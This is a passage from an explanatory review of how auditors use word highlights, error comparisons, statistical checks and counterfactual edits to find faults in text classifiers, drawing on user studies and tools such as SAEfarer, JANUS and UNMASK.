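Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and word length again affected the ratings. Capitalization also had an effect. The estimate for a word entirely in capitals was 1.9 units higher than for a lower-case word on the continuous scale underlying the ratings in the statistical model, although the standard error was almost 1. An initial capital added 0.4. In a third experiment, 60 English-speaking crowdworkers saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model, and word length still affected their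 ratings. Showing the scores as bars above the words removed this effect, but not the effect of a word's rank.

Neighbouring words can also affect how important a highlighted word appears. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked, for example, whether the colour of "New" affects how important "York" appears in "New York". They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a language model presented as a fact-checker.

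With random colours, a darker word to the left made a word of medium shade seem more important if the two formed a phrase, and less important if they did not. Over all combinations of shades, the fitted effect spanned about one unit on the continuous scale for a left neighbour in the same phrase, and about 0.3 for a right neighbour outside the phrase.

Both of those effects were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.05). With SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase. Neighbours therefore probably affect how people read a highlight, but it is unclear which ones matter most. The effect of word length was more robust and appeared again in both experiments.

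Neither group asked participants to judge whether a prediction was right, so their results do not show that misreading leads to bad audit decisions. The distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, and a word's length is unlikely to make anyone mistake a pale word for a dark one. The distortions matter more when an auditor compares words of similar shades. In the puppy comment, for example, because "stupid" is a strong insult, a reader might think it slightly more important to the prediction than its colour indicates.

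### How much a sensible or odd highlight proves

Even an auditor who reads the colours correctly learns little about whether a prediction is right from how reasonable the highlighted words look. Reasonable-looking highlights are evidence that a prediction is right only if they are more common among right predictions than among wrong ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more common they are.

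Dhara and Sheth's toxicity classifier was correct for 62% of the comments it flagged. Suppose, with invented figures, that the highlights look sensible for 80% of the correct flags and 70% of the mistaken ones. By Bayes' rule, a sensible highlight then raises the chance that a flag is correct from 62% to 65%, while an odd one lowers it to 52%. An auditor who overturned every flag with an odd highlight would discard slightly more correct flags than mistaken ones.

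The gap should be small because a toxicity classifier learns which words usually appear in toxic comments, and people tend to find the same words toxic. The highlight on a false positive can therefore look sensible, as in the puppy comment. The medical articles posed the same difficulty, since a relevant keyword looked just as convincing in an article that only mentioned the topic in passing as in one that was about it.

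Odd highlights can accompany correct predictions, because the classifier may have learned a real pattern that readers don't know about. According to Qu and colleagues, people who make up a review of a Chicago hotel often give the hotel's full name, including the city, which makes "Chicago" a useful clue that a review is fake. They found that city names were also among the strongest signs of fake reviews for hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A reader who rejected predictions because "Chicago" was highlighted would be overruling a fairly accurate classifier for using a valid clue.

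A reader would still have some reason to be suspicious of the word "Chicago". It helps little in spotting a fake review of a Houston hotel, and when Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on Chicago reviews and tested it on reviews from the other three cities, its F1 score was only 0.70. An odd word can be a good reason for a prediction in one set of texts and a poor one in another. An auditor needs more texts to tell which, because the highlight on a single review looks the same in both cases.

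Odd highlights sometimes come from the attribution method. *UkrMeme* (2026), a study of persuasion in Ukrainian memes, compares the words that a model gave as its reasons with the tokens selected by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through the network to the input. Of the tokens that only this method selected, 14% in one dataset and 21% in another fell into a leftover category. The study attributes this to the method's tendency to give weight to function words and punctuation. A strongly highlighted comma may therefore have little to do with whether the prediction is correct.

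The figures of 80% and 70% are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones. Chen and colleagues suggest asking users to rate how reasonable each explanation looks, then checking whether the ratings are related to the model's errors. Without that information, an auditor cannot know how much weight to give an explanation that looks right.

### What people say and what they choose

People's decisions can differ from how they say they use highlights in interviews. In Chen and colleagues' biography task, participants saw a wrong prediction with a highlight 39 times. They had judged 17 of those cases correctly on their own, but got only 9 right with the classifier's answer and the highlight. This is overreliance, which means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. In the 65 cases where the prediction was right, they improved from 47 correct answers to 58. The gains and losses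 nearly cancelled out, leaving their overall accuracy at 64%.

In ten cases, participants replaced their own correct answer with the classifier's wrong one. In three of these they agreed with the highlight, and in three they said they had only a weak opinion. In the other four they disagreed with the highlight, for example because the marked words seemed meaningless, but still accepted the prediction, although the strategy people describe would have led them to reject it. Participants in the image experiments of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also relied on predicted labels rather than attributions.

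Participants could have used the biography highlights to spot likely errors, because the classifier was more often wrong when the red and blue words nearly balanced. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the words nearly balanced on 21 of the 39 occasions when the prediction was wrong and on only 10 of the 65 when it was right. Few participants mentioned the balance.

People did better with the similar biographies. When the classifier was wrong, they got 19 of 39 cases right, compared with 20 when they had worked alone. Their overall accuracy was 71%. People noticed when the classifier had got both of the similar cases wrong, and they acted on that warning. Across the two tasks, 11 of the 26 participants preferred the attribution scores, often because the scores were easier to take in, but 7 of those 11 performed better with the similar cases.

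These are small numbers from an exploratory study that deliberately included many errors. Participants always saw the classifier's answer with an explanation, so the study cannot separate the highlights' effect on overreliance from that of the answer itself. Inattention is a less likely cause, though, because participants had to talk through their reasoning, which probably made them engage with the explanations more than they otherwise would.

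In the study of medical articles, what participants said about the highlights also differed from what they did. Although 25 of the 30 said they used the highlights to scrutinise predictions, participants agreed with the classifier about 58% of the time with or without the highlights and confidence values. Accuracy was 63% with these aids and 60% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eleven people said the highlights made them faster, but participants took an average of 120 seconds per article with the aids and 105 without.

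People's average confidence did rise, from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and their sense of understanding the predictions rose from 3.3 to 5.3. A moderator with the same experience would become more confident in their decisions without making noticeably better ones.

Ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) includes a think-aloud study of why people's opinions of AI assistance did not match their performance with it. Naveed and colleagues found that participants preferred written explanations to highlights on all six of their scales, including one for decision support, but did not test whether anyone made better decisions. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so participants may just have been reporting which explanation they liked.

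## Comparing correct and incorrect predictions

A second common strategy is to compare errors with similar texts that the classifier got right and look for differences. This can help an auditor judge an odd highlight such as "Chicago", explain known errors, and find out how far a fault extends. The auditor needs correct labels to make the comparison.

### From one error to a count

The auditor usually starts with a confusion matrix. For a toxicity classifier, it has four cells: harmless comments the classifier passed, harmless comments it flagged, toxic comments it flagged and toxic comments it missed. An auditor investigating the puppy comment would read all the flagged harmless comments, or a random sample if there are too many. The errors users complained about would be a poor substitute, because people complain about some kinds of error more than others.

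Next, the auditor needs to compare these errors with correct predictions from two cells of the confusion matrix. Harmless comments that the classifier passed have the same correct label as the false positives, so differences between the two groups may show what triggers the error. Toxic comments that the classifier flagged received the same prediction as the false positives, so similarities may show what it mistook the harmless comments for. In both comparisons, the texts should be as similar as possible in length, topic and source. If most false positives are short chat messages and most of the correct cases are long discussions of encyclopedia articles, dozens of words will differ between them for reasons unrelated to the errors.

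The auditor then compares the highlights in the two groups and writes down a pattern that someone else could check. For example, "The classifier flags harmless comments more often if they contain 'stupid'" can be tested with a word search, but "The classifier overreacts to rudeness" is too vague. Finally, the auditor counts how often the pattern holds in all the comments, including those they haven't read.

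People often don't count how often a pattern occurs, or have no way to. In interviews for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a practitioner who works with image classifiers said that he couldn't tell from a few examples of bad model attention whether they were "a real pattern or merely subtle noise". Another had no measure of how much the cases he found mattered across the whole dataset.

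### A worked example with 1,000 comments

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 harmless comments and suspects the word "stupid". The figures are invented.

| Harmless comments | Wrongly flagged | Correctly passed | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "stupid" | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Without "stupid" | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| All | 85 | 915 | 1,000 | 8.5% |

The word "stupid" appears in 40 of the 85 errors (47%), but an auditor also needs the correct cases to tell whether the word is connected with the errors. The word "the" might appear in 60 of the 85 errors, an even larger share, and also in 640 of the 915 comments that the classifier passed. The error rate would then be 8.6% with "the" and 8.3% without it, so the word would have almost no connection with the errors. "Stupid" appears in only 60 of the 915 correct cases (7%). The classifier is wrong about 40% of the harmless comments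 with the word and 5% of those without it.

The same table shows how many of the errors the pattern could explain. If the error rate for comments with "stupid" fell to 5%, those comments would have 5 errors instead of 40, and the total would fall from 85 to 50. The pattern would not explain the remaining 50 errors, which are more than half of the original total.

The auditor can also learn from the 60 comments that contain "stupid" but passed, which show that the word doesn't always trigger a flag. Suppose that 45 of the 100 comments with "stupid" also contain "you" or "your", and that the classifier flagged 35 of these but only 5 of the other 55. The error rates are then 78% for comments with "you" or "your" and 9% for the rest. This suggests that the classifier reacts to insults that seem aimed at the reader, so it would flag the puppy comment but usually pass a complaint about a stupid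 printer. The highlights might have given the auditor this idea, for example if "stupid" was dark red in both groups but "your" had some colour only in the flagged comments.

A word search is enough to fill in such a table, but highlights help the auditor choose which of several thousand words to count. They also steer the auditor towards faults that involve particular words and away from those that don't, such as a failure to recognise sarcasm.

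The table has two other limits. It leaves out toxic comments, so it cannot show whether the classifier should give "stupid" less weight. If the word helps the classifier catch hundreds of real insults, giving it less weight would replace some false positives with false negatives. The table also shows only an association between the word and the errors. Comments with "stupid" may differ from the rest in other ways, so the auditor would have to edit some of them to confirm that the word itself causes the errors.

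### How practitioners compare images

The most detailed observations of people using this strategy come from image classification. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues first interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners about how they would check an image classifier. The practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from one image and checked it against others, though most did not properly validate it. They also compared images to make sense of errors. Some wanted summary figures, such as the percentage of images of a class in which the model had relied on the same object.

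The researchers used these interviews to build a tool, and 18 practitioners then each spent an hour using it on a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had planted faults in the classifier through its training photographs. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus and no training photograph of another species did, but some test photographs of Gila woodpeckers had no cactus.

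Clicking on a cell of the confusion matrix opened four columns of photographs. If the cell held birds of species A that the classifier had misclassified as species B, the columns showed these errors, the reverse errors, and the correct predictions for each species. Each photograph came with a saliency map, which highlighted the pixels that most influenced the prediction.

Participants identified an average of 3.5 faults along with a suitable remedy, and some found as many as seven. They learned, for instance, that the classifier recognised pine grosbeaks by the colour red. This works for males, but the females are yellow, and the classifier confused them with American goldfinches. Five participants suggested splitting some species into separate classes. The classifier also mistook one American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made the bird look reddish.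 Participants needed both the general pattern and the misclassified photograph to work that out.

These results do not show how much the comparison helped, because nobody did the same task without the tool. The researchers also raised four particular failures with participants after letting them explore freely.

Some participants wrongly assumed that the features behind the classifier's correct predictions must be good reasons, and so dismissed the features behind its errors as irrelevant. A classifier can identify a woodpecker correctly because of the cactus in the image, or misidentify another bird while using features of the bird itself. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this assumption. Others inferred a pattern from very few images and didn't check it. One participant decided early on that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species, found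 images that seemed to confirm this, and didn't investigate which colours and species were involved.

Participants concentrated on the errors in the confusion matrix and rarely thought to ask whether correct predictions were made for bad reasons. Some noticed such cases by chance because the four-column layout showed correct predictions next to the errors, which is an advantage over a plain list of mistakes. With the same layout for a toxicity classifier, an auditor looking for false positives would also see comments like the threat to poison a dog, which the classifier correctly flagged, but only because of the word "stupid".

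The strategy also requires more than one error of the same kind. The classifier had mistaken a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both with long experience with image models, could suggest a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no similar errors to compare it with.

Few practitioners work through all these steps in their jobs. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they deal with failures before releasing an image model. Their workflows varied widely, they overlooked some kinds of failure, and they generally did not use tools from research.

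### Ranking patterns by their errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that automates part of the search, and demonstrates it on a classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the classifier's internal activity while using only a few of its own units at a time. Each unit, called a feature, ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as sports statistics or hostages. The autoencoder in the demonstration has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for any one token.

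Nobody can inspect thousands of features, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it collects the articles in which the feature is active on at least one token and makes a confusion matrix from those articles alone. The user then chooses a predicted label and a correct label. If the predicted label is "Business" and the correct label is "Sci/Tech", SAEfarer ranks features by the percentage of their articles that are Sci/Tech stories mislabeled as Business, from highest to lowest. The user can also choose all errors, or all articles wrongly labeled Business.

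This is the calculation in the top row of the invented table. If a feature were active exactly when a harmless comment contained "stupid", its error rate among harmless comments would be 40%. The ranking avoids the mistake of looking only at errors. It can still put trivial patterns at the top, since a feature that is active in only two articles, both misclassified, scores 100%. SAEfarer therefore shows each feature's error rate alongside how often the feature is active.

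The ranking also gives weak activity the same weight as strong activity. For example, one feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but it is also weakly active on the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. That article counts as much towards the feature's score as an article about the Space Shuttle.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who researched model interpretation. After a tutorial and some practice, each student had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier. The students mostly found the rankings helpful and clear, but the tool showed only the most active token of each article and a few tokens around it. This was a problem for features with high error rates. The classifier's apparent errors sometimes seemed reasonable from the snippets, and the students could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

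In one of the paper's examples, the classifier assigned an article labelled Business to World, and a feature that responds to nuclear weapons was active. The snippet includes the words "using 'em as weapons". A reader would need the whole article to tell whether the classifier made a mistake because "weapons" was a figure of speech, perhaps for patents or prices, or whether the article is about an actual war and has the wrong label.

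The missing context also made features hard to understand. The rest of an article can affect how active a feature is, so the feature may respond differently when a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box. Most of the students wanted to see all the features active in a given text, but the tool shows one at a time.

The pilot shows that people with relevant training can use the tool, but not that it leads them to real faults. The students explored without a known fault to find, so the accuracy of their findings could not be scored. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings show only that a feature is associated with an error, not that it causes the error.

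### Grouping errors and filtering them

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that developers want to see errors in groups. The researchers interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and then surveyed 31 model developers. The survey presented two imaginary debugging tools, one for a bird classifier and one for a credit-scoring model. Each tool showed one misclassified case and up to ten training examples that might explain it, and respondents adjusted the display to their liking.

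Some respondents commented that one error may represent a wider problem, and that it would help to connect the training data with a group of similar errors. Nguyen and colleagues count only four mentions of this idea, which is weak evidence of general demand. But the survey showed respondents a single error and did not ask about groups, so respondents raised the idea unprompted.

Respondents had a much clearer preference for the size of groups of training examples. They chose the maximum of ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one or two. They said that several examples gave them a better overview and let them check their idea about the error, although some also wanted to keep the number manageable. Because of the limit of ten, it is unclear whether they would have preferred more.

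*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) tested whether filters help people find problems. The 16 participants, mostly PhD students with experience of machine learning, examined a model's answers to questions about images. The model had also written an explanation for each answer, and each explanation had an automatic quality score. Participants had ten minutes to find as many faulty explanations or doubtful scores as they could.

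Each participant did this once with ExCritique and once with a spreadsheet-like display, using a different set of questions each time. The two displays contained the same information. The spreadsheet let people sort by one score at a time, while ExCritique let them select only correct or only incorrect answers, narrow these by ranges of several scores, and view a map that placed similar questions close together.

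Participants reported an average of 2.44 problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). They opened about the same number of cases with both (6.25 and 5.56), so the filters probably helped them choose cases that revealed more problems. One participant needed "two clicks" to find a combination of scores that would have taken a lot of scrolling in the spreadsheet. Another repeatedly switched between correct and incorrect answers to see how the scores differed, the same kind of comparison as in the invented table.

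The gain is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47 extra problems. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, so participants may also have reported more false alarms. The task also differs from a text audit, in which people look for causes of misclassification and report patterns. Participants instead looked for flaws in written explanations and reported individual cases. The experiment therefore supports using filters to find cases worth reading, but it does not show that they help people draw better conclusions.

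### Patterns that arise by chance

The easier it is to compare groups, the more patterns an auditor can try, and some will look convincing by chance. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the 1,000 harmless comments and has no effect on the classifier. Since 8.5% of all the comments are errors, there is about a 5% chance that three or more of those ten will be errors. An auditor who tries 200 such words can expect about nine of them to have an error rate of at least 30%. If the auditor reports only those nine, they will look like serious faults.

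*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) offers a remedy called JANUS. The auditor first lists yes-or-no properties, such as "contains 'stupid'" or "is longer than 50 words", and splits the labelled examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the program calculates the difference in error rate between discovery examples that have it and those that don't. In the invented table, this difference is 35 percentage points.

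The program then creates decoys. It takes a property and shuffles its yes and no values among the examples, so that the same number of examples have the property but the choice of examples is random. Any difference in error rates that remains is due to chance. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, and if R(τ) real properties and D(τ) decoys show a difference of at least τ, then

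estimated share of false findings = (L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ)

Suppose an auditor tests 50 words against 200 decoys with a threshold of 20 points, and 10 words and 8 decoys have a difference at least that large. Since 4% of the decoys passed, about 2 of the 50 words should pass by chance, so an estimated 20% of the 10 words that passed did so by chance. Repantis and colleagues allow at most 10%, so the program would search for a threshold that keeps the estimate within that limit.

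The program tests the properties that pass again on the holdout set. It reports a property only if the same group again has the higher error rate, the difference is at least 10 percentage points, and both groups contain enough examples. The word "stupid" would easily pass the comparison with the decoys. If its 100 occurrences were assigned to comments at random, about 8 or 9 would be in misclassified comments, and a count of 40 would almost never occur.

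Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on a language model that answered 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, but four of those five also involved long chains, so reporting six separate faults would exaggerate the findings. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties tested.

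The errors on these benchmarks may still have followed patterns, despite the empty result. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 points or more. An auditor who guards against false patterns with a few hundred labelled texts will therefore miss many real ones.

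JANUS's decoys have no particular advantage over standard statistics. A conventional test, which shuffles the errors and corrects for the number of properties, selected the same six patterns. With the same holdout check applied to both methods, JANUS falsely confirmed at least one pattern in 3% to 9% of simulated audits that contained no real patterns, compared with less than 2% for the conventional test.

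JANUS requires a list drawn up without looking at the errors in either set, so an auditor who gets ideas from highlights should read the highlights in one batch of comments and do the counting in another. If the auditor thought of "stupid" after seeing it in dark red on a dozen false positives, those false positives cannot also count as evidence for the pattern.

### When the label is wrong

The comparison also depends on correct labels. Suppose that 20 of the 40 flagged comments with "stupid" are real insults that careless annotators marked as harmless. The classifier was right about those 20, which leaves 80 harmless comments with the word and 20 errors among them. The error rate falls from 40% to 25%, which is still well above 5%, but half of the apparent errors can be fixed by correcting the labels.

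Label faults can account for most of the errors in a test set. The GE maintenance classifier in *The record is part of the task* used technicians' reports about cockpit displays to predict which parts had been replaced, and its labels came from records of parts issued. When the engineers reviewed the 168 misclassified reports, they attributed only 35 errors to the model. They judged that in 126 cases the prediction matched the report but the parts record did not, and that in the other 7 the fault fitted none of the available classes.

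In one of the 126 cases, the technician had traced a blank display to the processor card and also reported a damaged key panel. The classifier predicted that both had been replaced, but the parts record listed only the key panel. In 61 cases, the report described a faulty part but no matching part had been issued. By contrast, in one of the clear model errors, the report described failed key-panel tests and the classifier predicted that nothing had been replaced. The classifier was also bound to be wrong when a unit needed a new power-supply card, because it had no class for that part.

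At face value, the classifier's own mistakes affected fewer than 3% of the 1,279 test records, not the 13% implied by the labels. However, the engineers did not judge the reports blind, and nobody measured how much they agreed with one another. The figure of 126 out of 168, like the 40 out of 85, also lacks a comparison with correct cases, so nobody knows how many of the 1,111 correctly classified records also contain a conflict between the report and the label.

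Highlights are little help in identifying mislabelled examples. In the image experiments in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, attributions could not conclusively separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones. The auditor has to read the text and compare it with the labelling rules.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, turn this into a procedure for language models that label texts according to a codebook, a written set of rules. The auditor finds the classes with the weakest results and uses the confusion matrix to see which classes the model confuses. For each major kind of error, the auditor reads five affected documents, or up to ten if the cause is still unclear. The auditor then decides whether the model's prediction conflicts with a clear rule, the label it was scored against conflicts with the rule, the rule is unclear, or the case raises a question that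 the codebook doesn't settle.

Tai and Li rewrite a rule only if the same problem with its wording appears in most of the documents reviewed, and they test the new wording on documents they did not use for the diagnosis. They applied the procedure to a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan and another for statements about European summits. In both cases, the revised rules reduced the targeted errors.

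The summit codebook also shows why an unclear rule can be mistaken for a model error. Its original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders probably used some conventions that they never wrote down, which a model can't learn from reading the codebook.

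Tai and Li's reviewers see the model's prediction along with the text and the label, so the prediction could influence their judgment, as it could the GE engineers'. An auditor can guard against this by hiding the prediction and mixing correctly classified texts in with the errors, much as *The record is part of the task* recommends for a future audit.

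## Editing the text to test a suspicion

Comparing errors with correct predictions can show that a classifier mislabels harmless comments more often when they contain "stupid". To find out whether the word causes those errors, an auditor has to change it and run the classifier again. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit because it shows what the classifier would have done with a slightly different text.

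### From a dark red word to a prediction

To turn a highlight into a testable claim, the auditor names the suspected word and writes down what the classifier should do if the suspicion is right. The auditor then changes only that word and runs the classifier again. The prediction has to come first because almost any result can seem to fit a suspicion afterwards.

Suppose the auditor suspects that "stupid" is enough to get the puppy comment flagged. If so, the classifier should pass the comment when "stupid" is removed, and flag it as long as "stupid" stays, however the other words are changed. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is still 0.5.

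| Version of the comment | Prediction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your dog is a stupid adorable menace | (original) | 0.86 | flagged |
| Your dog is a silly adorable menace | pass | 0.24 | passed |
| Your dog is a goofy adorable menace | pass | 0.21 | passed |
| Your dog is a stupid adorable rascal | flag | 0.81 | flagged |
| Her dog is a stupid adorable menace | flag | 0.35 | passed |

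The last prediction fails. The comment was flagged only when it contained both "stupid" and "your", and "menace" hardly mattered. The colours alone could not have shown that both words were needed. The result fits the earlier counts, in which 35 of the 40 wrongly flagged comments with "stupid" also contained "you" or "your".

The auditor can't tell from one comment how general the fault is, so they repeat the edit on others. Suppose the classifier passes 31 of 40 wrongly flagged comments when "stupid" is replaced with a milder word. Any edit can move a score that is close to the threshold, so the auditor also runs a control, changing some other word instead in each of the same 40 comments. If the classifier then passes only 2 of them, "stupid" is very probably responsible for most of these errors. The auditor can also run the test in reverse, by adding "stupid" to harmless comments that the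 classifier passes.

### When an edit changes more than the word

After each edit, the auditor has to check that the correct label hasn't changed, preferably by asking someone who hasn't seen the scores. Replacing "stupid" with "silly" leaves the puppy comment as harmless as before, but the same edit to "You're too stupid to vote" makes a real insult milder, so the classifier may be right to pass the edited version.

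An edit can also make the text unnatural. Deleting only "stupid" leaves "Your dog is a adorable menace", and the score may change because of the grammatical mistake. Replacing the word avoids the mistake, but the new word has its own associations. "Special", for example, is often sarcastic, so a classifier might have learned to treat it as an insult. This is a reason to try several replacements, as in the table, and to be suspicious if their scores are very different.

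The right replacement also depends on the claim being tested. Replacing "stupid" with a near-synonym such as "silly" is a good test of whether the classifier reacts to that particular word, but not of whether it reacts to mild rudeness in general, because some of the rudeness remains.

A word may have contributed to a prediction even if changing that word leaves the prediction the same. In "What a stupid idiot", either insult was enough for the label, so the auditor would have to change both to get a different label.

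### Checking a suspected shortcut automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this kind of test. Their program looks for shortcuts, meaning surface patterns that go with a label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid".
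2. The program keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
3. It looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, such as harmless comments with "stupid". It keeps the pattern if the classifier gives these examples the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model judges whether the label still applies. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with comments.
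5. The program calculates the change in the probability of the associated label for each pair of texts, Δp = p(edited) − p(original). It counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the program to classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that passed the second step, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Both were trained on the same data, so finding an association in the data was not enough to show whether either model had learned it.

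Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern in the toxicity classifiers. Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points in BERT and 66 in RoBERTa. But when a comment contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat these figures as upper limits on what each pattern contributes. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them to comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

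One of their examples shows how hard it is to remove a pattern completely. In the original sentence, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's rewrite, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is unknown. The code counted the negation as removed because its list of negative words did not include "cannot". A classifier that reacts to negation in general could still react to the edited sentence.

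For film reviews, the program found no shortcuts among the 13 word patterns it could test, and removing words such as "terrible" or "excellent" changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. However, the edited reviews had to stay positive or negative, so they must have expressed the same opinion in other words. The classifier may well have used the deleted words in the original reviews and found enough other evidence in the edited ones.

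The program can test only patterns that a line of code can detect. It could check a suspicion about the words "stupid" and "your", but not one about sarcasm.

### Why the scores can't replace the edit

An auditor cannot, in general, use integrated gradients or SHAP highlights to predict the result of an edit without making it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear. Completeness determines what the scores add up to. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

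In a model with a single input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. If those outputs are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.6, whether a slight increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The auditor wants to know what happens near the actual input, but the score depends on the distant baseline.

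Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output does or does not respond to small changes in a feature. If someone guesses at random, their chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true and their chance of being right when the second is true add up to 1. Their theorem is that no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a higher total if the models are about as flexible as ordinary neural networks.

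This worst-case result shows that any rule will fail on some models, not that highlights usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments with real models, but those used tables and images rather than text. Linear models are an exception, because their weights show exactly what any edit will do. An occlusion score is itself the result of an edit, but it doesn't show what would happen if the auditor replaced "your" with "her". For questions like that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs.

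### Can people predict the output?

People might still learn enough from explanations to predict a model's output, an ability that researchers call simulatability. An auditor who understood the toxicity classifier should be able to predict which edited comments it would flag.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images and the classifier's results on them, which were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of these 12 images, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

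People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). Across both groups, participants' accuracy was 79.4% when the classifier had correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it had raised a false alarm and 36.7% when it had missed the animal. They were therefore worst at predicting errors, which are what an auditor cares about. Participants expected the classifier to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these photographs. However, the photographs included no correct rejections, and the researchers caution that their design does not allow firm conclusions about each kind of result.

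The maps did change what people noticed. Parts of the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features participants mentioned when they saw maps and 55% when they didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that someone who notices a horse's legs still doesn't know how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden. A map also can't mark a property of the whole image, such as its contrast.

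Explanations can look more useful than this in text experiments, depending on what people have to predict. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine ways of selecting words or short phrases, two of them random. The classifiers were small neural networks that sorted product reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by field. A method gained 1 point when a participant gave a confident right answer and 0.5 for an unsure one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

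In one task, participants guessed the label from only the three words or phrases that most favoured the classifier's confident prediction. LIME's selections scored 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.07. LIME's scores were nearly as high when the classifier was wrong (0.64 on both). The selected words revealed the classifier's answer, but guessing that answer from "comfortable" and "love" does not teach people what the classifier would do with another review.

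The other two tasks were closer to what an auditor needs, and the explanations helped much less. In one, participants compared highlights from a good and a poor review classifier to decide which classifier was more reasonable, and no method did significantly better than random highlights. In the other, participants saw words for and against a low-confidence prediction, along with the probabilities, and guessed the correct label without reading the text. When the prediction was wrong, every method had a negative score, so people mostly chose the same wrong label as the classifier.

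In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The volunteers then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an edited, or counterfactual, version of the question. An edit might change "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. The volunteers made their predictions first without an explanation and then with one that GPT-4 had written.

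Prediction accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. The gain was largest, from 0.76 to 0.82, when the edit added background facts to the question. For questions that GPT-3.5 had altered, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure such small effects reliably. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although some of that rise may come from seeing each question a second time.

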